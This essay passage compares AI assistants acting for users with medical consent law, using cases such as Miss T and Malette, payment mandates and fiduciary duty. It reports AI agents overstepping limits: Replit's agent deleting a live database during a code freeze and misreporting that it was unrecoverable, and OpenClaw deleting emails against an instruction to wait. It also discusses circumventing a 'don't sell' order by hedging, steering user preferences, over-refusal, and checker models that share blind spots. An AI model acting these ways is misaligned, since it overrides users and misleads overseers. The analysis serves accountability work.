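An assistant that asked permission for every action would be safe only in theory. The 2025 Spec warns that confirming trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". Suppose an assistant makes 40 requests a day, and one in 200 should be refused. On average, the user will approve requests for five days before reaching one that should be refused, and will probably approve it out of habit.

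When an assistant constantly asks for permission, the user's approval is formally consent, but it is poor evidence that the user made a decision. Miss T signed a form refusing blood, but nobody had read it to her or explained it, and Lord Donaldson did not think her signature was conclusive. Constant requests may even protect the developer better than the user, because the developer can later cite the click as evidence of consent.

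One response is to predict the answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how people decide whether an agent may use their personal data, then trained a model to predict those decisions. Participants' answers varied with the context, but each person was fairly consistent within a context and tended to agree with other participants. The model predicted 85.1 percent of decisions correctly, and 94.4 percent of those where its confidence was high. Without a record of a person's earlier decisions, its accuracy was 66.9 percent, but even a few past decisions improved accuracy substantially.

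The gap between 66.9 and 85.1 percent is encouraging for predicting individuals and not just the average person. This work is also easier to build on than the research on patients, because a user can correct a wrong prediction the next day and the model can learn from it. Still, an assistant that makes 20 confident predictions a day at 94.4 percent accuracy will make about one mistake a day. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.944²⁰, or 68 percent. Sometimes the assistant will only withhold data the user would have shared, but other times it will disclose something the user wanted to keep private, which a later correction can't undo.

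The safest use for such a model is to decide which questions to ask the user. The assistant could go ahead when the prediction is confident, the data are harmless and the user has agreed to this arrangement. It could collect uncertain but non-urgent requests into a single evening message. It would still ask right away about anything that is costly or hard to reverse, or that the user has previously refused. Users would also be more likely to read the questions if there were fewer of them. Developers have their own reasons to want fewer interruptions, which is the kind of conflict of interest that fiduciary duties are meant to control, so they should not be the only ones to decide what counts as harmless.

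### Refusals that get lost

In the best-known failures of AI agents so far, the user had given a plain instruction and the agent acted against it. Subtle inferences about what the user wanted had little to do with these failures.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent made by Replit. He had declared a code freeze, which meant that the agent should change nothing, but it deleted his live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. It also said it had "panicked", but a model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence of what caused it. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones so that an agent working on a test database could not destroy a live one.

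Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, had a similar experience in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. By her account, she asked it to suggest which emails to delete or archive and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger, and the conversation outgrew the amount of text the model could handle. The software compressed the earlier part into a summary that left out the instruction to wait, and the agent started deleting emails. She messaged it from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and stopped it there.

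In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had read routine instructions as permission for things nobody had authorized. These cases show that such failures happen, but not how often, since nobody publicizes the cases where an agent waits as told. OpenAI tests its models on a range of scenarios drawn from the Spec and reports broad improvement over time, but a small set of representative examples is unlikely to include a conversation long enough for the model to lose an instruction.

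Hospitals lose patients' refusals in much the same way. A summary omitted Yue's instruction, just as the fax that doctors sent a judge about Rosa Pindo Mulla omitted her written refusals of blood. In both cases, whoever acted next relied on the shortened version. By her own account, Mary Schloendorff refused an operation three times, and the surgeons still performed one. Lemkin's case is more like that of Georgette Malette, whose doctor knew she carried a card refusing blood and transfused her anyway. But her doctor had reasons that a court could examine and reject, and it isn't clear that Replit's agent had anything corresponding to a reason.

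To keep a refusal from getting lost, it should be stored where the next decision-maker is bound to find it, which for patients may mean a register or a bracelet. The 2025 Spec warns that software may truncate long conversations without the user knowing which parts the model can still read. It also asks for a structured record of the agreed scope, including permitted tools, maximum cost and a time when the assistant must stop. OpenAI says the record is meant to let the platform enforce and audit the scope, but it could also preserve a refusal. Any other agent the assistant brings in must work under the same limits and obey the same orders to stop.

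A record helps only if something enforces it. Replit's separation of databases is stronger than any instruction because it works even if the agent ignores what it was told. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a middle course for its always-on agents, called dots. Users decide what a dot may do on its own and can write custom rules, and a separate check takes place before it acts. Surgical teams do something comparable when they pause before the first incision to confirm aloud the patient's identity, the operation and its location on the body. But as the judge in Madrid discovered, a second opinion adds little if it rests on the same faulty summary, so the check should go back to the user's own words.

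### The share sale

In the share-sale example, the user on the long flight has told the assistant not to sell, but the price has collapsed and the assistant predicts that the user would now want to sell. What the assistant should do depends on whether the user can answer, what the instruction covered and, in a few cases, whether the sale could be undone.

| Can the user answer? | What the user said | Can the sale be undone? | What the assistant should do |
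|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any of the instructions below | Either | Ask, and hold the shares until the user replies |
| No | "Don't sell, even if the price crashes" | Either | Hold |
| No | "Don't sell" | Either | Hold, and prepare a sale for the user to approve |
| No | "Don't sell before Thursday's merger", but the merger has fallen through | Either | Hold |
| No | The same, with a standing permission to limit losses | Yes | Sell |
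| No | The same, with a standing permission to limit losses | No | Sell only if the permission clearly covers a loss like this |

The assistant should first try to reach the user, since many planes have internet access, and anyone the user has named for such occasions. If the user replies "sell", the new instruction replaces the old one, just as a capable patient can revoke even a refusal she called irrevocable. If the user reads the message and doesn't reply, the assistant still has no permission. The ship's surgeon could infer consent from Mary O'Brien's raised arm, but the assistant can't infer it from an unanswered message, which could mean many things.

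If nobody answers, the assistant has to work out what the instruction covered. An instruction not to sell "even if the price crashes" clearly covers a crash. A bare "don't sell" is less explicit, but falling prices are the most obvious reason to sell in a hurry, so the user could easily have foreseen a crash. Lord Donaldson allowed doctors to ask whether a patient meant her refusal to cover what had since happened, but not to conclude that she would reverse it if she could speak. The user's past trades are relevant only to whether the user would reverse the instruction, not to what it was meant to cover.

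A user's past choices may not be good evidence that they would permit an action they have now refused. Someone who sold their investments in every previous crash and regretted it might tell an assistant "don't sell" to avoid doing it again. The instruction would then be a small self-binding directive, meant to guard against the same wish to sell that the assistant predicts. An assistant that trusted the old pattern over the new instruction would defeat the instruction's purpose.

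The merger is a harder case because the instruction rested on an assumption that turned out to be false. Miss T's refusal of blood lapsed for a similar reason, and her doctors could then rely on necessity to save her life. But if the user's instruction lapses, the assistant still has no permission to sell. It needs some other authority, such as an earlier request to keep losses below 20 percent while the user is away.

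Whether the sale can be undone matters only if the assistant has some authority to sell. An ordinary share sale can't really be reversed, because the user can buy the shares back only at the new price. Suppose the user's 1,000 shares have fallen from $100 to $60 each, and the assistant sells them for $60,000. If the price recovers to $80 before the plane lands, that money will buy back only 750 shares, before fees and taxes. If a broker let customers cancel a sale for free within 24 hours, the assistant could interpret a vague permission more generously, but it still could not sell against a clear instruction.

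An assistant could get around the instruction not to sell the shares by betting against the same company, so that gains on the bet would offset losses on the shares. While the bet lasted, the user would be in nearly the same position as if the shares had been sold. According to Mowshowitz, under the October 2026 Spec the model must not get around prohibitions by delegating or acting indirectly, and this bet would be a good example of what is forbidden.

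Holding the shares will sometimes cost a user a great deal of money, and the prediction that they wanted to sell will sometimes have been right. But users who want protection from a crash can leave a stop-loss order, which tells a broker to sell if the price falls to a chosen level. An assistant could suggest one before the flight, when the user can still say yes or no. A user who comes home to a loss can also give the assistant more freedom next time, but if the assistant has sold the shares, the user has little reason to trust it with any other instruction.

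## Evidence, conflicts of interest and outside review for AI

OpenAI and Anthropic write the rules for their own assistants, train models to follow them, and largely judge for themselves how well the models comply. A doctor who decides what an unconscious patient would want has less freedom. Courts decide how much proof she needs, other doctors may have to agree with her, and a patient who recovers fully can still sue her.

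### Why borrow a profession's rules

Such institutions may be needed even if an assistant only has to satisfy its user's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences cannot guide an assistant by themselves. Preferences are often incomplete, as when someone can't rank a demanding career against more time with a child, and they change as people learn, age or adapt to their circumstances. An assistant that serves someone for years must therefore decide which preferences to satisfy, and the preferences themselves don't settle that.

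Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that the people who rate a model's answers during training usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would enjoy it. On this view, developers already train models to meet the standards of a role, although they describe this as learning preferences. The paper concludes that an assistant should follow the norms of a good assistant. It should admit that it is unsure what the user wants and not pretend to know the best answer to a hard choice. It should let the user's values change without manipulating them, and respect other people.

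This is a reason to look at medicine, where people have spent more than a century working out how someone in a particular role should act when another person's wishes are uncertain. But a secretary may be a better model than a doctor for an AI assistant that answers mail, and a trustee may be a better model for one that manages savings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the details of the role for society to decide.

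One doubt about applying medical ethics to AI is that an AI system belongs to no profession. A doctor trains for years under supervision and holds a license that a regulator can take away. A model may have more medical knowledge, but it has no license to lose and nobody can sue it. Society grants doctors discretion, such as the freedom to judge what an unconscious stranger needs, in return for training and accountability, which is a good reason not to give an AI assistant the same discretion. The assistant should still be bound by a doctor's restraints, because even people without medical training must not operate on someone against their will.

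### Proof of what a user wants

A standard of proof, like the one Missouri applied to Nancy Cruzan's wishes, stops people from taking over someone's affairs merely by making a plausible claim about what that person would want. An AI assistant that sells shares because "the user would want to sell" relies on the same kind of claim.

Payment companies have done detailed work on recording what users want, because merchants and banks need to know whether a customer authorized a purchase. One principle of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action". Suppose a user wants an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent restates in ordinary language what it thinks it should buy, and the user approves and signs this, typically with a cryptographic key stored on their device. The signed mandate can list the goods, the permitted ways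 to pay and an expiry date, and the merchant can produce it in a dispute. Mastercard has developed a compatible record with Google. Fourez (2026) explains in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that this record links the user's identity and instructions to what the agent then did.

Repeating the request back to the user improves on the form Miss T did not read, though a hurried user may not read the agent's version either. An expiry date avoids disputes like the one over Mrs W's twenty-year-old refusal of blood. But these records cover purchases, not actions such as deleting emails or sending messages in the user's name. They are also designed to show what the user allowed, so a general refusal such as "don't sell my shares" would need a separate record.

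Neither system sets a standard of proof for inferences. A mandate can prove that the user wanted the shoes, but it doesn't set how sure an assistant must be before doing something the user never mentioned. As in medicine, the standard should rise with the harm a mistake would cause.

The developer should bear the burden of proof when an assistant has acted against a user's refusal. For advance refusals of blood, Mr Justice Munby put the burden on whoever relied on the refusal, in order to preserve life. That reason doesn't apply to a brokerage account, and the developer usually has the logs. Missing logs should not cause the user to lose the case.

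### Deciders who stand to gain

People who profit from a decision tend to read ambiguous evidence in their own favor, even when they mean to be honest, so medicine tries to limit their influence. American rules on emergency research require agreement from a physician not otherwise involved in the study. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) gives the more ordinary example of a physician who recommends a drug trial and should tell the patient about any financial interest in the drug. The separation is never complete, since many doctors earn more when they treat a patient.

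An AI company that sells advertising has a similar interest in what its assistant recommends. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), US Senator Edward Markey has questioned seven major AI companies about advertising safeguards and introduced a bill to ban chatbot advertising to minors. Users may not see the conflict. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's first message, can contain secret company instructions that may conflict with the user's requests.

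Users can sometimes protect themselves from sponsored recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that adding a short request defeated them in twelve language models, but it treats harmful sponsored products as an exception that calls for regulation. Even for harmless products, the request helps only users who suspect a problem and know what to type.

A conflict of interest is harder to remove when it enters a model's training. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, compares an AI company with a financial adviser, whose commission is at least separate from the advice. If a company trains its assistant to keep users engaged, the company's commercial interest helps shape the advice itself.

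Lange objects to only some of the measures a company might use in training. Signals that track real benefit to users create no conflict of interest. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect substitute, and a company that knows they mislead is disloyal if it keeps using them because a correction would reduce engagement. Measures tied to keeping customers or making money from them create a conflict from the start.

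Lange thinks a company that cannot eliminate such a conflict must neutralize it or, failing that, stop the conflicted activity. To neutralize it, the company could separate the teams responsible for engagement from those that design the assistant's behavior. It could also commission independent reviews of training, record the reasons for its decisions, and make particular people answerable for them. But both teams would still depend on the same revenue, so separating them is a weaker safeguard than bringing in a physician from outside a medical study. Lange accepts that these measures will work only if engineers learn to disentangle engagement from the other things training rewards.

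### AI companies as fiduciaries

Erickson and Lange would both apply fiduciary duties to AI. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer, trustee or doctor, is trusted with power over another person's interests and must use it loyally. Erickson argues that when a company designs a chatbot to seem like an attentive adviser, users should be able to expect an adviser's loyalty from it. The chatbot would have to serve their best interests, protect their private information, and either disclose conflicts of interest or decline to advise. For example, if its owner had taken money from payday lenders, it would have to mention this to a user asking about business loans. Erickson notes that conversational AI currently has no such duty.

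One of the three objections Erickson considers is that a chatbot is a tool, and nobody expects loyalty from a hammer. Erickson answers that chatbots, unlike hammers, simulate an adviser, and that the duty of loyalty can fall on the companies that make them. The second point is enough to answer the objection.

Another objection is that the duty would be impractical or would hold the technology back. Erickson replies that law firms and medical offices could have said the same, and that AI companies have plenty of money. This reply is less convincing, because a lawyer can turn away a client whose opponent she already represents, but the same AI assistant may be advising a landlord and his tenant about the same dispute. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work. Critics of an earlier proposal for digital platforms in general also feared that the fiduciary label would displace stronger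 regulation. Lange's proposal is narrower, covering only assistants that people come to rely on over time, and is intended to add to regulation.

The remaining objection is that a duty to serve users' best interests could lead an assistant to overrule them. In Erickson's example, a user asks for advice on the best vape, and an overprotective assistant refuses because vaping is unhealthy. Erickson thinks the assistant should give the information with a warning and refuse only egregious requests, but concedes that the line is hard to draw.

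Medical ethics offers a clearer precedent for cases where a user has refused something. Ms B's doctors owed her a duty of loyalty, but it never entitled them to keep her on a ventilator after she refused it. Such a duty governs how fiduciaries use the powers they have been given and does not add to those powers.

Lange addresses this with a separate duty of good faith. A developer might change an assistant so that it pushes back more often, believing that this is better for users, and might announce the change in advance and expect to lose money by it. Lange thinks the developer would still wrong users who had set up their assistants to work differently, because they never authorized the developer to act on its own view of their good. Lange would require a stronger justification for such a change and, where possible, a setting that lets users decline it.

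This protects users from a well-meaning company as well as a greedy one. Oddly, though, someone who signed up the day before the change would have a complaint that someone who signed up the day after would not, because Lange gives developers wide latitude in designing a new assistant.

### Second opinions and appeals

The judges in Karen Quinlan's case let her doctors disconnect her respirator only if a hospital ethics committee agreed that she had no reasonable possibility of regaining awareness. In Claire Conroy's case, the judges required review by two outside doctors and a public ombudsman. Such reviews catch individual mistakes and keep people from being the only ones to evaluate their own decisions.

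The least expensive form of outside review for an AI assistant is a second AI model that checks the first. Suppose each model correctly judges 90 percent of the time whether a user has permitted an action. If their mistakes are independent, they agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of cases and are both wrong in only 1 percent. If they instead agree in 95 percent of cases, each is wrong alone in half of the remaining 5 percent, or 2.5 percent. Since each is wrong in 10 percent overall, both are wrong in 7.5 percent, and the checker misses three-quarters of the first model's mistakes.

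Separately trained models often give very similar answers. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, cautions that whether they agree too much depends on what one compares them with, since some questions are hard for every model. The choice of comparison matters for explaining the agreement, but a checker that fails on the same hard questions as the model it checks doesn't help the user with those questions, whatever the explanation.

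Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes research showing that equally accurate models can make conflicting predictions about the same person. If two models disagree about whether a user allowed something, the assistant should ask the user.

For most decisions, the user is also the best reviewer. Outside reviewers are more useful for judging a system as a whole. Lange wants them to have no commercial relationship with the developer, but to have access to its training data and monitoring and the authority to publish what they find.

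Such reviewers would not decide individual complaints. A user who says an assistant acted without permission must usually complain first to the company that built it. An independent ombudsman, like those many countries have for banks, could examine the logs and order compensation without the cost of a trial.

### Liability when things turn out well

Georgette Malette won damages for a transfusion that she had refused and that may have saved her life. Because liability for battery doesn't depend on the patient doing badly, doctors can't override a refusal and count on a good outcome to protect them from paying damages.

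American payment law comes close to the opposite rule. Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. OBA's *Reg E FAQs* explains that a transfer is unauthorized only if the person who made it had no actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) imagines an agent that uses a customer's debit card to buy 260 chicken nuggets. The customer may struggle to show they received no benefit.

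Another firm's alert, Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), adds that the law presumes a transfer to be authorized once the consumer has given an agent payment credentials, even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. Applied to medicine, the same reasoning would treat Mary Schloendorff's entry into the hospital as authorization for her operation.

The rule is reasonable because it decides when a bank must refund a customer, and a bank cannot know what the customer told an agent. But it leaves users to claim against someone else, probably the developer. Fiduciary law would help if the developer had been disloyal. In Lange's example, a trustee who invests trust money in a venture she personally profits from is in breach even if the venture succeeds. But an assistant that sells shares against instructions, purely for the user's sake, has disobeyed the user without being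 disloyal. If the price then falls further, the user has no financial loss to claim.

European lawyers have proposed rules that protect consumers better. The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) describes model rules that would limit a consumer's responsibility for what a digital assistant does when it departs from reasonable expectations. Suppliers would also have to let consumers confirm or object to the assistant's actions, or opt out entirely. The rules are only a model for legislators. At the webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang worried that they might be unfair to traders who deal with an unpredictable assistant, and Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission thought some obligations were too rigid.

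None of this quite replaces the tort of battery. A fixed payment to any user whose refusal an assistant overrides, whatever the outcome, would come closer. The amount would need to be set carefully. Ms B received only £100, but if one faulty model overrode a million users, the same award to each would cost its developer £100 million. That might encourage caution, or it might keep useful assistants off the market. Setting a lower payment for faults the developer could not have found, and a higher one for those it knew about, would reduce the risk of losing useful assistants.

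### One mistake, many users

Suppose 1,000 patients each have a different doctor, and each doctor independently has a 1 percent chance of misunderstanding a certain kind of refusal. About ten doctors will get it wrong, and the chance that they all will is practically zero. Now suppose a single model acts for all 1,000 patients and has a 1 percent chance of containing the same misunderstanding. The expected number of mistakes is still ten, but there is a 99 percent chance of no mistakes and a 1 percent chance that the model will misunderstand all 1,000 patients' refusals.

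*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalizing the concern that institutions using the same model lose the benefit of having many decision-makers. Ms B had that benefit, since a doctor at another hospital offered to take her. If every hospital had relied on the judgment that she lacked capacity, she would have had nowhere to go. Doctors are not fully independent either, since they learn from the same textbooks and may share prejudices, but a patient can at least look for one who disagrees.

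A shared model also has advantages, since repairing it helps every user at once and its developer can find patterns that no single family or hospital would notice. Lange argues that developers have a duty to look for these patterns, and that a company is at fault if it could have detected a growing harm but chose not to, even if its decisions turned out well. This monitoring involves watching users more closely, which gives the company more power over them. A company may limit its monitoring to protect users' privacy, but Lange would not accept privacy as an excuse to avoid learning about harm.

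Developers can also limit the damage by trying each change on a small group of users first. An independent committee, like those that monitor emergency research, could watch for overridden refusals and halt a release before it reached everyone.

### Preferences that the assistant helped to form

An assistant can influence the evidence it relies on. The online essay *Consent across power differentials* illustrates this with a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in any situation. She may sincerely want to respect the child's wishes, but she can produce any sign of them she looks for, even by accident.

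Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, model this problem mathematically. At each time *t*, the world is in state *x*ₜ, and the user has preferences *θ*ₜ and beliefs *b*ₜ. The values of all three at time *t* + 1 depend on their values at time *t*, on the AI's action *a*ₜ, and on how the system presents information, *m*ₜ. Methods that treat *θ* as fixed leave out how it changes. A system rewarded for satisfying its user can succeed by serving *θ*, but also by moving *θ* towards something easier to satisfy. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls a version of this "preference laundering", in which a system's objectives gradually become the user's own wishes.

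Suppose 100 users each hold shares in a single company, and 50 of them would want to sell in a crash. An assistant that predicts "sell" for everyone is right half the time. It then sends them alarming summaries of the financial news for six months, after which 90 would want to sell. With the same prediction, its score on a test of accuracy would rise from 50 to 90 percent, although it has learned nothing about any of the users.

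Nobody knows how strong such effects are in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies in which personalizing messages made AI about 3 percentage points more persuasive, and others that found small effects or none. It also warns that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users. Small effects could add up over years, but they need not. People's choices affect what they see, which in turn affects their choices, but *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that this cycle does not always escalate. It concludes only that a repeated choice may reflect an existing preference, earlier exposure, or both.

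Doctors influence preferences too. Kanwal and Tran cite a classic experiment in which people liked a treatment more when told how many patients survived it than when told how many died, although the numbers were equivalent. But a patient can usually hear the same facts from a nurse, a relative or another doctor. An AI assistant that summarizes someone's news, mail and options may be their main source for all three.

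Kanwal and Tran propose reflective endorsement as one safeguard, which means judging what happened by the preferences the person has at the end and requiring any dissatisfaction to stay below a set limit. This has the same weakness as the "thank you" theory of psychiatric treatment, because the system may have produced the satisfaction. The 100 users might well be grateful for a sale they would have opposed six months earlier.

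Bounded influence, another safeguard in *Constructive Alignment*, deals with this better. It compares the preferences people are expected to have under the system with those they would have under a baseline system, and limits both the total difference and the largest single shift. In the share example, a developer could estimate the baseline by giving a random group of users neutral summaries. If 52 percent of that group would sell, compared with 90 percent of the other users, the system's usual summaries are responsible for most of the change.

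A limit on influence, however, restricts good changes as well as bad ones. A user may change their mind for a good reason, such as learning from an assistant that it is risky to hold shares in only one company. Someone must also choose the baseline and the limit, and a developer that profits from the change should not choose them alone. A simpler protection is to give more weight to instructions that users gave before the influence began. If a user said "don't sell" in January but wants to sell by June because of the assistant's own summaries, the assistant should not treat the new wish as a reason to set aside the January instruction.

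### When a refusal affects other people

Bob's refusal of a feeding tube can settle what happens to him because leaving him alone is always an option, and it overrides no one. In many decisions that people might hand to an AI system, every option overrides someone.

Suppose an assistant runs the central heating in a building with 100 apartments and can set only one temperature for all of them. To save money, it proposes lowering the night temperature from 20°C to 17°C. Seventy households accept and thirty refuse. If one refusal can block the change, the temperature stays at 20°C and the seventy must keep paying for heat they don't want, which they could also refuse. A rule that favors the existing temperature doesn't solve the problem, because if the building had started at 17°C, the same rule would have let any of the seventy block an increase to 20°C.

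Counting preferences is not enough either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a majority can easily impose serious harm on a minority. They suggest that AI systems serving many people should follow standards that those people negotiate and that can be justified to each of them. These standards may sometimes include a veto. For example, most users might enjoy a model that copies copyrighted stories, but the copyright owners could still have the right to refuse.

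The building's assistant should first look for a way to avoid making one decision for everyone. If each apartment had its own thermostat, each household could choose its temperature and pay for it. Otherwise, the residents need a procedure, such as a vote under rules they accepted when they moved in, and the assistant should carry out the result. This still overrides the refusals of the thirty who lose, but their neighbors make the decision instead of a machine estimating what is best.

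Some individual claims should hold regardless of how the neighbors vote. If 17°C would be dangerous for a resident with a heart condition, the building should provide her with a heater. If another resident refuses to have a sensor in his bedroom, the assistant should manage without it. His refusal is much more like Bob's, because it concerns his own home and has little effect on the others.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that where people have not actually agreed on norms, AI systems could follow the ones they would agree to. This may be unavoidable for small gaps in the rules, since nobody can negotiate everything. But Ronald Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts applies here too, so the imagined agreement cannot bind the thirty households that said no. The assistant might predict the result of a vote almost perfectly, but it should still let the residents vote, because they can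 be asked. It also should not write the only notice explaining the proposal, since that would let it influence how they vote.
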